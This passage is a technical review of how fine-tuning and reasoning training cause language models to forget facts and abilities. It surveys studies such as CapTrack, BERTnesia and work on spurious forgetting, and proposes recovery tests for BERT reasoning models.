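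Real models don't guess completely at random. If a model always picks the same option when it can't work out the answer, it gives the same answers twice and its guesses need no correction. If it can rule out two of the four options, it guesses right half the time, which the formula doesn't allow for. Harmon and colleagues checked their measure against a stricter count, which includes a question only if two runs of the test agree on it before training and two runs agree on it after. The two measures were highly correlated and showed the same overall trends, so guessing probably distorts the measure less in practice than in the calculation above.

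Comparing results question by question can still mistake a formatting error for lost knowledge. Some models trained on programming put the right answer inside code, where the scoring software couldn't find it. Others gave a number when the test required a letter. Harmon and colleagues checked for such cases by having another language model read the responses and extract the answers. This reduced the apparent losses of one outlying model but left the general trends unchanged. They also caution that when a model misses a question it used to answer correctly, it may still have the knowledge but no longer produce it.

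### CapTrack: changes beyond factual recall

Facts are only part of what users can lose when a developer trains a model further. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, define forgetting more broadly, as any systematic change that makes a model's abilities or behaviour worse. Their test suite draws on 28 existing benchmarks, with about 19,300 examples and 52 measures in three groups:

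- what the model *can* do with an ideal prompt, such as recalling facts, solving problems and working in several languages
- what it *will* do by default, such as refusing requests or writing long answers
- *how* it carries out instructions, such as keeping to a format, using tools and remembering commitments over a conversation

Every result is a percentage change from the original model. Thede and colleagues call a drop of 1% to 5% minor, 5% to 10% moderate, 10% to 20% major, and anything larger catastrophic. Other language models act as judges for 14 of the measures. When the researchers compared ten judges, the results typically differed by about one percentage point.

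They tested seven models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with up to 80 billion weights, after further training on legal or medical material. The training was either supervised fine-tuning on 60,000 instructions with example responses or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses.

After the 80-billion-weight Qwen model was trained on legal data, its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, rose by 0.4% and its score for following instructions rose by 0.7%, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%. A test limited to the first two measures would have missed that loss.

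Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest changes, with an average decline of 12.7%, compared with less than 3% for DPO. The next table gives some results for supervised fine-tuning on legal data, averaged over the models in each family.

| Measure | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| share of the relevant points that responses cover | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| length of responses | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
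| use of lists, tables and similar formatting | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |
| following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |

Larger models were not consistently more stable. Gemma models also began refusing more tasks that lacked necessary information, with compliance dropping by 55%.

Whether all these changes count as forgetting depends on what users want. A lawyer may prefer shorter answers without bullet points, and refusing an incomplete task can be sensible. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that some changes are trade-offs rather than simple losses. But a model that covers fewer of the relevant points has probably become less useful, even if it retains the knowledge to cover them all.

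CapTrack is less informative about facts because its knowledge category combines factual questions with mathematics and programming. Scores in this category fell by 4.3% for Llama and 11.3% for Gemma, but mainly because of mathematics and programming, so the figures don't show that the models lost many facts. CapTrack also compares average scores within each benchmark, so it can't detect when a model loses some facts and gains others. The Qwen model's exam score rose by 0.4%, for example, but the model could have both lost and gained many facts.

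Relative changes can also be misleading. A fall from 80% to 72% and a fall from 20% to 18% are both 10% declines, but the first affects four times as many questions.

### Loss on general text

The easiest test to run needs no questions. The developer calculates the model's average prediction loss on ordinary text that it hasn't trained on, before and after fine-tuning. Every predicted word contributes to the result, and the loss changes gradually, unlike P@1. A sharp rise is a useful warning that something has gone wrong.

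A small rise in loss, or none, is much less informative, because few words in a text depend on a particular fact. Suppose one predicted word in a hundred does, and fine-tuning cuts the typical probability of the correct word there from 50% to 5%. The loss on those words rises by 2.3, but the average loss rises by only 0.023, which for BERT would be from 2.12 to about 2.14. A slight improvement in predicting the other 99 words would offset that rise.

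Word prediction can improve while factual recall gets worse, as it did in the two *BERTnesia* models trained with the masked language modeling (MLM) objective. Wallat and colleagues also trained BERT on the LAMA facts, written as short sentences such as "Albert Einstein was born in Ulm", and hid only the answers. In that case, factual recall improved and word prediction got worse.

| Passes over the LAMA facts | Google-RE | T-REx | Loss on Wikipedia text |
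|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10% | 29% | 2.12 |
| 1 | 11% | 44% | 2.88 |
| 2 | 12% | 48% | 3.45 |
| 10 | 96% | 87% | 5.42 |

After ten passes, BERT could correctly complete most of the facts in this form, but the probability it typically gave the correct hidden word in ordinary text had fallen from 12% to 0.4%. A model can therefore become very bad at predicting text in general and still answer many factual prompts it was trained on.

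Loss also depends on the text used to measure it. The *BERTnesia* model with the lowest loss on Wikipedia had trained on SQuAD, whose passages also come from Wikipedia, so some of its improvement may reflect practice with that style of writing. Using several kinds of text would make this effect easier to spot. Calculating a separate loss for names, dates and other words that complete a fact would make the measure more sensitive to lost knowledge.

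### What a sound test would include

To find out which facts a model has lost after training on deduction, a developer first needs to record the original model's answers to a set of factual questions, asked without premises, as a baseline. If the developer keeps only the questions the model got right, some of those answers will have been lucky. In the example with 1,000 questions, the original model got 800 right. If it answered those 800 again, it would get only about 750 right, an apparent loss of 6% before any training. The developer can avoid this by choosing the questions with one run and measuring the baseline with another. BERT always gives the same answer to the same cloze prompt, so its second run would need different wordings.

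Each fact should appear in several wordings, none of which resembles the templates in the reasoning data, and each wording should be scored separately. If the model now fails on one wording out of five, it has probably become more sensitive to phrasing. If it fails on all five, the fact itself is harder to recover, though this wouldn't prove that training had erased it.

The test also needs a control model trained without deduction, like the one suggested for BERT. Thede and colleagues made a similar comparison for legal training by also training the same models on an equal amount of general material from Tulu 3, a public collection of instructions and responses. Some abilities declined less than after legal training and others declined more, with no consistent advantage for the general material. This suggests that the legal content was not the main cause of the decline.

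The developer should also repeat the training with different random seeds. Harmon and colleagues used at least three seeds for each test and Thede and colleagues used three, but in both studies the seeds changed only a finished model's answers. Repeating the test is worthwhile because large models' output is usually partly random, but it doesn't show how much the result would differ if the model were trained again. That is the more important uncertainty for small, unstable fine-tuning runs such as those with BERT-large.

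Finally, the developer should publish the result for every question, as Harmon and colleagues do, because this makes the comparison more precise. In the example where 150 questions go from right to wrong and 50 go the other way, the fall of 10 points has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Someone with only the two averages would have to treat them as independent and would estimate the standard error at 1.9 points. Results for each question also show whether repeated training runs lose the same facts. If they do, something about the reasoning data probably makes those facts more likely to be lost. If each run loses different ones, many of the original answers were probably near ties between a right answer and a wrong one.

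## Is the knowledge erased or only out of reach?

BERT-base completed "A flea is a parasitic ____" with "insect" before reasoning training and with "drone" after training by cloze-filling. Training may have destroyed whatever linked fleas to insects in the weights, or the link may still be there while something else, such as a new preference for narrower words, outweighs it at the output. The anchor score doesn't distinguish between these two possibilities.

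Some invented scores show the difference. Suppose BERT first gives "insect" a score of 6, "animal" 4 and "drone" 3. If training lowers "insect" to 2, the fact is gone, and no one could tell from the scores that "insect" used to win. If training instead adds 4 to every narrow word, including "drone", then "drone" wins with 7, but "insect" still beats "animal" by 2. Subtracting the 4 restores the old answer, along with every other fact that the same change had hidden.

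Four kinds of test can tell these cases apart, and each can also produce a right answer that the model had not stored.

| Test | What the researcher does | What else could produce the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompt | asks again in other words or in another context | the new prompt gives the answer away |
| Retrained output layer | freezes the rest of the model and trains a new last step | the new layer learns the answers itself |
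| Brief retraining | trains on some of the old items and tests the others | the retrained items teach the tested ones |
| Partial undoing | subtracts part of the weight change | the model simply returns to an earlier stage of training |

Recovering an answer shows that the model still had the knowledge, provided the test rules out the explanation in the last column. Failing to recover it is much weaker evidence that the knowledge was erased, because a different test might have succeeded.

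### A new output layer on a frozen model

Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) define the second test in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*. They freeze the network, train the best possible linear output layer on the old task's training data, and measure its accuracy on the old task's test data. They do this before and after the network learns a new task, and call the fall in accuracy *representation forgetting*. It can be much smaller than the fall in accuracy of the network's own answers. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, call the first loss deep forgetting and the second shallow forgetting. In their pretrained models, deep forgetting was negligible even when very few old examples stayed in the training mix.

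An early study of BERT reached a similar conclusion. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, fine-tuned BERT-base on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (the MNLI dataset), finding answers in a passage (SQuAD), and parsing (working out the grammatical links between words). They froze each model and trained a small network, called a probe, to predict linguistic labels from the model's internal lists of numbers. The table gives the original model's score out of 100 on four of the eight kinds of label, and how much it changed after fine-tuning.

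| What the probe predicts | Original BERT | After MNLI | After SQuAD | After parsing | BERT with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| parts of speech | 97.5 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 | −13.6 |
| phrases | 84.4 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 | −12.9 |
| who did what to whom | 92.9 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 | −15.0 |
| relations between two things | 79.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −2.5 | −40.5 |

The last column gives a baseline, which is needed because a probe can learn a good deal even from a network without the relevant knowledge. Against that baseline, fine-tuning did little harm. Most of the drops were between 0.5 and 2 points, and repeating the fine-tuning could alone change a score by 0.7 points.

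Merchant and colleagues also compared the models' internal vectors layer by layer, before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on MNLI or SQuAD changed mainly the top layers, and the SQuAD model stayed close to the original through the seventh of its twelve layers. Fine-tuning on parsing changed layers further down, to the fourth or fifth. In the MNLI and SQuAD models, the vectors for ordinary Wikipedia sentences changed less than those for sentences like the fine-tuning data.

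Some models related to BERT are less resilient. Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021), in *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, trained probes on every layer of three models after fine-tuning. BERT mostly kept its linguistic information up to the ninth layer. RoBERTa and XLNet began to lose it at the fifth, and probe accuracy in their upper layers fell by more than 35% and 70% respectively. Even so, accuracy at the best layer of each fine-tuned model stayed within 2% of the original, so the information was still present in the lower layers. Durrani and colleagues suggest that BERT is more resilient because it stores the same information in many places.

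Facts seem more fragile. Merchant and colleagues found falls of at most 2.9 points after training on SQuAD. Wallat and colleagues, who also retrained output layers, could not find 55% of BERT's facts in any layer after training on the same data. The studies used different measures, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but there are good reasons to expect a gap.

Linguistic structure consists of a few patterns that recur in every sentence, so a probe can learn what a noun looks like from thousands of examples and then recognise new ones. Much of the information is also in the word itself. A probe that saw only the list of numbers BERT assigns to each word, before any layer had processed it, still scored 88.5 on parts of speech. The link between fleas and insects, however, is a single association that a probe could not work out from other facts. Fine-tuning also tends to use grammar,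 since a model can hardly find an answer in a passage without it, so the loss helps to preserve it. The raven problems don't depend on knowing anything about fleas, so training on them doesn't help to preserve that link.

### Asking in another way

A model may also fail because it infers the wrong task from the prompt. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed in 2024 that fine-tuning changes which task a model infers from a prompt more than it changes what the model can do. They tested for recovery by changing the prompt, and the old behaviour returned when the prompt looked less like the fine-tuning data, according to O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024) say in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models* that the evidence for the proposal came from synthetic data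 and small transformers.

The idea can be written as a sum over the tasks *t* that a model might take a prompt to pose:

*p*(answer | prompt) = Σ *p*(*t* | prompt) × *p*(answer | *t*, prompt)

Suppose the original BERT always treats the flea sentence as a request to recall a fact, and gives "insect" a probability of 20.1%. If reasoning training cuts the probability of that reading to 9%, and "insect" is never the answer under any other reading, the probability of "insect" falls to 1.8%. "Drone" would then be the top answer at 1.9%, even though the model's knowledge of fleas would not have changed.

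Sun, Yang and colleagues looked for this effect in models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights that had learned several tasks one after another. One model had last learned to sort questions by topic. When the researchers gave it an older task, deciding whether one sentence implies another, it replied with a topic, "Health and Wellness".

Researchers first gave the models the opening part of a correct explanation. Performance recovered, but full recovery on two of the old tasks took 40% of the explanation for the largest model and 80% for the smallest. Their own check found that anything beyond the first 20% could contain hints about the answer. They then took 100 questions per task that a model had once answered correctly but now got wrong. For each question, a program searched for meaningless text that would bring back the right response when added to the instruction. It succeeded more than 90%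 of the time.

That figure is hard to interpret because the search looked for strings that produce the right answer, or the start of an explanation leading to it. Some of the tasks have only two or three possible answers, and a program that can try many strings might get a model to give any of them. It would help to know how often the same search can produce a *wrong* label. The problem is worse for facts. A string found by searching for "insect" would be little evidence that BERT stores the fact that a flea is an insect, so a fair prompt has to be chosen without using the answer.

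### Retraining on some of the old items

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, coined the term "spurious forgetting" and designed a test that can't reveal the answers to the model. They invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They first trained a model on statements about 100,000 of them, for example that Curtis Chase Emley was born on May 28, 1952. They then trained it to answer questions about the same people, and finally to answer questions about 20,000 new people.

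In the first 150 of the last stage's 62,500 training steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. Zheng and colleagues doubted that so few steps could erase so much. They copied the model at many points, trained each copy on half of the old questions in a single pass, and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%. The copy from the end of the stage scored 96%; without the retraining, the model scored about 20% at that point.

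Practice on other people's birthdays can't reveal Emley's, so the model must have kept nearly all the facts. The comparison understates the recovery, because the retrained copies had to get the whole answer right, while the untouched model only had to get the first token right. But the retraining took a lot of data. With six questions about each of 100,000 people, half of the questions would be 300,000, far more than the new task contained. So the result shows that the facts survived, but it doesn't show that a few examples would bring them back.

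Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop to a loss of *task alignment*, the model's ability to apply what it knows to a particular kind of question. The first 150 steps changed the weights along nearly the same directions as the earlier training on questions, which suggests they were undoing it. It is less clear why this would happen when the new questions have the same form as the old ones.

Experiments that teach a model one fact at a time give weaker evidence that it still stores facts it can't recall. O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on 20 invented facts in turn, such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C". When training repeated each fact in the same words, the final model answered only 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly. In 54 cases it got every question about a fact wrong, yet the statement it had been trained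 on typically kept 69% of the log probability gained in training. About 69% of the wrong answers contained material from a later fact, so newer facts may have been crowding out older ones.

O'Neill and colleagues point out that the sentence's probability is an indirect measure. It covers every word, so it could stay high because the model retains the fact that Zorvathine is a metal, even if it has lost the temperature. They did not show that anyone could recover the forgotten facts.

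In another experiment, they varied how the model learned an old fact and, separately, how it learned the ten facts that followed. Teaching the later facts through varied examples instead of one repeated statement raised accuracy on the old fact by 38 percentage points. Varying the examples for the old fact made no clear difference. What a model can still recall may therefore depend heavily on how narrow the later training is, although the repeated statements also changed the weights more.

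### Facts that come back without help

In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (October 2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues described a case in which forgetting reverses itself. They also used invented biographies, but they controlled which answers the old and new people shared. For each attribute, they randomly split the 127 to 221 possible answers into two lists. They then created two groups of 2,000 people each, giving everyone in group A answers from the first list and everyone in group B answers from the second. They trained a small transformer on both groups together until it recalled every fact.

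They then trained it on 500 new people and never showed it the old ones again. If the new people's answers came from both lists, recall of both groups declined slowly. If the new answers all came from the second list, group B was mostly unharmed, but recall of group A went through three phases:

- *Collapse*: recall fell quickly, before the model had learned most of the new facts.
- *Recovery*: recall partly returned as the model learned the new facts.
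- *Erosion*: recall then declined slowly and did not come back.

In a transformer with the usual kinds of layer, recall of group A fell from 100% to 53% by step 30, rose to 93%, and then declined to about 75%. In a simpler version, recall fell to 12%. Even at that low point, the correct answer ranked first among the answers on its own list for 86% of the group A facts. The correct answers were mostly being outscored by answers from the other list, just as "drone" outscored "insect" in the invented scores while "insect" still outscored "animal".

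### Three conditions for the collapse and recovery

To find the cause, Palit and colleagues built a much simpler model, an associative memory, which stores pairs of keys and values. The key stands for the question (whose employer?) and the value for the answer. Each key is a list of *d* numbers with two parts:

*k*ᵢ = √*α* · *μ* + √(1 − *α*) · *e*ᵢ

*μ* is the same for every fact, while *e*ᵢ is random and specific to fact *i*. The number *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys have in common. The memory multiplies the key by a table of weights to get a hidden state, *h*ᵢ = *W*₁*k*ᵢ. It then rescales *h*ᵢ to a fixed length (normalisation) and uses a second table of weights to turn the result into a score for each answer.

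Training on a new fact changes *W*₁, and so moves the hidden state of every old fact whose key overlaps with the new one. The random parts hardly overlap if *d* is large, so any two keys overlap by about *α*. Adding up the effects of all the new facts gives the main equation, in which *h*(old) is the hidden state of any old fact and *δ̄*(new) is the average error gradient of the new facts:

rate of change of *h*(old) ≈ −*α* · *δ̄*(new)

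The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all the old hidden states move in the same direction and by the same amount. This is the rule from Ren and colleagues, that interference depends on similarity, applied to many new facts at once. The effects of what the new facts have in common add up, and most of the other effects cancel out. Here the new facts all have answers on the second list, so the shared shift raises the scores of that whole list and hides the facts of group A.

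A second equation describes how the size of the shift, *s*, changes over time:

d*s*/d*t* = *α*√*d* · *σ*(*σγ*(shared) − *sγ*(own)) / (*s*² + *σ*²)^(3/2)

Here *σ* is the size of the fact-specific part of a new fact's hidden state. The term *γ*(shared) measures how far the shared direction favours the correct new answers over the model's current predictions, and *γ*(own) measures the same for the fact-specific part. Everything outside the inner brackets is positive, so the shift grows when *σγ*(shared) exceeds *sγ*(own) and shrinks when *σγ*(shared) is smaller.

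At first the shift grows for two reasons. *γ*(shared) is positive because moving towards the second list improves the predictions, and *γ*(own) is negative because the model is confidently wrong about the new people. Once the model predicts answers from the second list, the shared direction can't help it choose between them, and *γ*(shared) drops to about zero. When the model has learned the individual facts, *γ*(own) turns positive. Normalisation fixes the total length of the hidden state, so a large shift now leaves too little of that length for the part that identifies each answer. Training therefore shrinks the shift, and the old facts reappear.

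The collapse and recovery need three conditions, and Palit and colleagues removed each in turn.

| Condition | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| The keys share structure (*α* is well above zero) | no collapse, only gradual forgetting |
| The new answers are concentrated in one part of the vocabulary | no collapse, only gradual forgetting |
| The network normalises its hidden states | recall collapses and never recovers |

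Erosion has a different cause. Each new fact also moves each old hidden state slightly in a direction specific to the new fact, by an amount that depends on how much the random parts of the two facts' keys overlap. These movements accumulate, and nothing in the training reverses them. When the model later got a group A fact wrong, it gave the answer of the most similar new fact twice as often as that of a random new fact.

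The transformer behaved as the simple model predicts. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in the scores of group A's facts, recall at the low point rose from 53% to 99%. Changing the learning rate and batch size moved the low point in the simpler transformer from step 34 to as late as step 100, but the model had always learned 36–44% of the new facts by then. The low point therefore tracks the share of new facts learned rather than the number of steps.

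### Removing one direction from a pretrained model

Synthetic biographies meet the three conditions by design, so Palit and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights that had been trained on ordinary text. They tracked 422 real-world facts, and the model recalled 87% of them at the start. In one set of runs, it learned about invented people whose names reveal nothing about their employers or home cities. In another, it learned which companies make various real products. None of the new answers began with the same token as an old one.

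Recall of the old facts fell in both cases. It partly recovered with the invented people but kept falling with the products. Palit and colleagues explain that the kind of product in a new question is a clue to the kind of company, so a shared direction remains useful for choosing an answer and training never removes it. They acknowledge that the two sets of facts also differ in other ways.

They then tested whether the missing facts were still in the weights. For each of the 112 weight tables in the model's layers, they calculated the change since the start of fine-tuning:

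Δ*W* = *W*(now) − *W*(start)

A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, splits any such change into simple pieces and ranks them by size. Each piece responds to one direction in the input and produces output along one direction. Because all the new facts contribute to the shared shift, it should be mostly in the largest piece. Palit and colleagues subtracted only that piece from each table and tested the model without retraining. As a control, they subtracted a random piece of the same size.

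| New facts | Training steps | Old facts recalled | Old facts, largest piece removed | Old facts, random piece removed | New facts recalled | New facts, largest piece removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% | 3% | 1% |
| invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% | 90% | 40% |
| real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% | 46% | 25% |
| real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% | 100% | 66% |

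Removing the largest piece of the change brought back most of the lost facts, though that piece typically held only about 15% of the change's squared size. Removing the random piece had no effect. For the products, much of the apparent steady erasure was a shift that training had never reversed.

The edit also made the model lose many of its new facts, so it might only have returned the model to an earlier stage of training. To check, Palit and colleagues compared each edited model with a checkpoint from ordinary training that recalled as many new facts. When both recalled 34% of the new facts about products, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the checkpoint 73%. When both recalled 66%, the edited model recalled 79% of the old facts and the checkpoint 72%. The edit therefore did more than reverse the training, though its advantage was smaller at 66%.

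This is the strongest evidence that facts can become inaccessible in a real language model without being erased, because the edit adds no new information about the old facts. It comes from one fairly small model that was trained on new facts rather than on reasoning. Palit and colleagues expect recovery during training to be weaker on real data, although the collapse may be more general.

### Did the BERT reasoners lose access or knowledge?

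BERT trained by cloze-filling seems to meet the three conditions, at least in part. It normalises its hidden states, as all transformers do. Its training prompts come from a small set of templates, so they share much of their structure. The answers are always nouns that name a member of some category, whereas the MLM objective hides words of every kind. Yuan and colleagues don't report how many different nouns there were, but the Wikidata training set has 4,124 examples and uses no answer more than 50 times, so there were between 83 and 4,124, or at most 14% of BERT's vocabulary.

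Cloze-filling is therefore more like training on new people whose answers all come from one list, while the MLM objective is more like training on answers from both lists. If the same mechanism operates in BERT, cloze-filling should push all of BERT's predictions towards the training nouns and hide many facts at once. This would fit the anchor scores on Leap-of-Thought, which were 6% after cloze-filling and 23% after the MLM objective. Part of that gap might then be recoverable.

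The shift would probably not reverse by itself. It reversed in the biographies of invented people because the model had to learn each new fact separately. A BERT reasoner can solve nearly all its training problems with one rule, copying a noun from the premises, so training would do little to undo whatever change the examples have in common. In this respect, the reasoning data are more like the products than the biographies.

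Other details fit this explanation less well. The anchors have no premises, so they may be too unlike the training prompts for the shift to affect them. Yuan and colleagues also built the anchors around words from the reasoning data, so some of the correct answers may be training nouns. A shift towards those nouns would leave such anchors intact, as it did group B, so their loss would need another explanation. Thousands of updates could also have eroded the knowledge itself. RoBERTa's success on Leap-of-Thought doesn't settle the question, because its training required it to keep using stored facts.

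Yuan and colleagues report no recovery test, and apparently nobody has run one on their models since. One could retrain BERT-base with each objective, save checkpoints during training, and apply the following tests to the anchors the model no longer completes correctly.

1. *Rank the answer among its peers.* Remove all the training nouns from the list of possible answers and see whether "insect" comes first among the words that remain. The original BERT should face the same shortened list.
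2. *Change the context.* Add irrelevant premises and vary the wording, without including the answer in any of the added text.
3. *Retrain the output layer.* Use masked Wikipedia text, as Wallat and colleagues did, but leave out the anchor sentences. Doing the same to the original BERT shows the best score one could expect.
4. *Retrain on half of the anchors.* Train briefly on one half and test the other. Yuan and colleagues retrieved up to ten sentences for each target word, so the halves must not share target words. Otherwise, practice on one sentence about insects could teach BERT to answer "insect" in the next.
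5. *Remove the largest piece of each weight change.* BERT-base has 72 large weight tables in its layers, six in each. A random piece of the same size would serve as the control, and an earlier copy with the same reasoning score would show whether the edit merely rewinds the training.

All five tests also need a set of similar sentences that the original BERT got wrong. If retraining on half of the anchors improves BERT's scores on these sentences as much as on the forgotten ones, it is teaching BERT to complete Wikipedia sentences rather than recovering lost knowledge. A modest recovery would also be hard to detect without more anchors. If the set has 287 sentences, as the published scores suggest, a score near 50% on half of them has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

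If the shared-shift explanation is right, removing the largest piece should help the cloze-filling model more than the MLM model, and should help most with anchors whose answers were never training nouns. If the cloze-filling model's score rose from 6% to about 23%, loss of access could explain the whole difference between the two objectives. If neither model improved, erosion would be the more likely explanation, and BERT would have to relearn the lost facts.

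## How much knowledge do recent language models lose when trained to reason?

BERT fills in single words and has at most 340 million weights. Today's reasoning models have billions of weights, write text from left to right, and work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers mostly train them in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the solutions that pass more likely.

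These changes could increase forgetting or reduce it. Cloze-filling trained BERT to predict a single noun, which it could copy from the premises. A worked solution trains the model to predict hundreds or thousands of words, many of them ordinary prose, so it gets more practice at general word prediction. The model may also need to learn few new facts. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) found that models improved almost as much when all the worked solutions were flawed, or when the problems came from a restricted set. They also improved substantially when trained only on problems they had already mastered. If worked solutions mainly teach a way of working, they should interfere less with stored facts than the unfamiliar facts that Kaplan and colleagues taught their models. But the datasets can be very large, and some cover only mathematics or programming, which could increase forgetting.

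### Almost 30 models, before and after

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* contains the widest set of measurements. Harmon and colleagues used 12 public benchmarks to compare almost 30 trained models with the versions they started from. Some started from a base model, which has only been pretrained, and others from an instruction-tuned model, which has also been trained to follow requests. The table gives results for 12 of the reasoning models, all corrected for lucky guesses. "Liberal arts" covers 19 subjects from the MMLU exam, including history, geography and law, and is the category closest to a test of stored facts.

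| Model (billions of weights) | Starting model | Forgetting | Backward transfer | Liberal arts known before | Liberal arts known after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ (32) | Qwen2.5 base | 5.4% | 10.3% | 81.9% | 86.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (32) | Qwen2.5 base | 6.0% | 10.0% | 81.9% | 85.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama (8) | Llama 3.1 base | 9.3% | 15.4% | 64.6% | 65.8% |
| s1.1 (7) | Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned | 7.7% | 9.1% | 73.0% | 71.5% |
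| s1.1 (32) | Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned | 3.9% | 6.2% | 80.9% | 82.4% |
| LIMO (32) | Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned | 2.6% | 6.2% | 80.9% | 83.7% |
| OpenThinker (7) | Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned | 12.6% | 7.7% | 73.0% | 59.2% |
| OpenThinker3 (7) | Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned | 8.4% | 9.7% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| OpenThinker2 (32) | Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned | 2.9% | 5.3% | 80.9% | 85.4% |
| OpenCodeReasoner (7) | Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned | 17.7% | 6.7% | 73.0% | 52.8% |
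| OpenCodeReasoner (14) | Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned | 14.9% | 5.8% | 79.6% | 68.3% |
| OpenMath2 (8) | Llama 3.1 base | 28.8% | 4.2% | 64.6% | 25.5% |

The published tables list OpenMath2 among the models that started from an instruction-tuned version. But its scores before training are identical to those of the Llama 3.1 base model, so it was probably compared with the base model.

Training a base model to reason generally caused little forgetting and larger gains, especially in mathematics, where the first three models in the table had backward transfer of 22% to 35%. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, a 7-billion-weight model, was one exception, with 21.4% forgetting. Harmon and colleagues read its answers and attribute this mainly to the model not following the prompt, since it sometimes wrote random text in several languages.

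Some of the same base models also went through ordinary instruction tuning, which allows a comparison that Yuan and colleagues' experiment lacked. Reasoning training caused no more forgetting than instruction tuning. In Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning caused 10.8% forgetting, compared with 9.3% for reasoning training. In Qwen2.5 32B, it caused 6.7%, compared with 5.4% and 6.0% for the two reasoning models.

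The s1.1 and LIMO models were trained on a thousand worked solutions or fewer and changed little. Results were mixed for models trained on large datasets. The 32-billion-parameter OpenThinker2 forgot only 2.9%, while both OpenCodeReasoner models, which were trained on programming problems, forgot about 15% or more and gained little. Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained these results.

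### Are the losses in culture and knowledge real?

Among the models trained from a base model, forgetting stood out in two categories, at 12% to 25% in "knowledge" and 16% to 29% in "culture". The tests in these categories are a poor match for their names, so the figures may not mean that reasoning training damages factual knowledge in particular.

The culture category contains only two tasks: judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible and recommending a film. The knowledge category has two sets of general questions from MMLU, but it also includes counting objects, which requires no stored facts, and answering questions about children's stories, which contain the answers.

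The prompts also differed. Harmon and colleagues gave the base models several worked examples to show the answer format, but gave the trained models only instructions. Examples can also show how strictly to judge whether a sentence is plausible, so leaving them out could lower a model's score even if it has kept its knowledge of the sport. The other results fit this explanation. Instruction tuning alone produced nearly the same culture losses, at 25% for Llama and 15% for the largest Qwen model. For a 32-billion-weight model, training started from an instruction-tuned model, so both versions got the same kind of prompt, and culture losses were below 8%. LIMO gained more in this category than it lost.

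The liberal arts scores, which are based on exam questions in many subjects, rose slightly in all three models trained from a base model on broad data but fell sharply in the models trained only on programming or mathematics.

Some of the fall in the programming models came from the format failures described earlier. Harmon and colleagues also found a large effect of this kind in Qwen2.5-Coder, which had continued pretraining on computer code. The model seemed to have forgotten a great deal when given a plain chat prompt, but much less when the prompt included a few examples. With the plain prompt, it might answer a question about a US president and then carry on with code, which made the answer hard for the scoring software to find.

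### Averaging the old and new weights

If training has moved the weights too far, a developer might try moving them part of the way back. In its simplest form, this method, called model merging, takes a weighted average of the two versions:

*θ*(merged) = *α* · *θ*(before) + (1 − *α*) · *θ*(after)

Here *θ* stands for all the model's weights, and *α* sets how much of the old version to keep. Harmon and colleagues tested this straight-line average, and another that follows a curve, on three models with 7 billion weights each. Merging OpenThinker with its starting model gave a small overall gain, but with moderate forgetting. Mixing in even a small share of the old weights made Qwen2.5-Coder worse. Merging damaged OpenThinker3 badly, and the merged model often repeated words or phrases without ever reaching an answer.

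Averaging two good models can produce a bad one because the layers depend on one another. If training has changed both what one layer produces and how the next layer uses it, the averaged layers may not work together. Harmon and colleagues suggest that their checkpoints were further apart than those in successful studies of merging, which also often combine eight or more models instead of two.

### Clearer cases of loss

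In *ReasonCACHE*, Gupta, Isola and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B on MetaMathQA, a set of about 400,000 mathematics problems with step-by-step solutions, for three passes (about 9,400 updates). Afterwards, the model did substantially worse on three benchmarks unrelated to mathematics: TriviaQA (general knowledge), PIQA (common sense about physical objects) and HellaSwag (predicting how a passage continues).

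TriviaQA is the most relevant because the model has to answer from memory, without a list of options. However, a model used to writing mathematics solutions might lose marks there for answering in the wrong form. This is a less likely explanation for the lower scores on PIQA and HellaSwag, because their standard versions in the testing software that Gupta and colleagues used compare the probabilities the model gives to the listed options, and the model doesn't have to write anything. So the damage probably went beyond format, but these two benchmarks measure common sense and text prediction more than knowledge of particular facts.

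*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports an even larger drop in a model with a billion weights. The model had learned to solve school math problems with compressed reasoning, in which lists of numbers inside the network replace written steps.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.07% | 25.44% | 25% |
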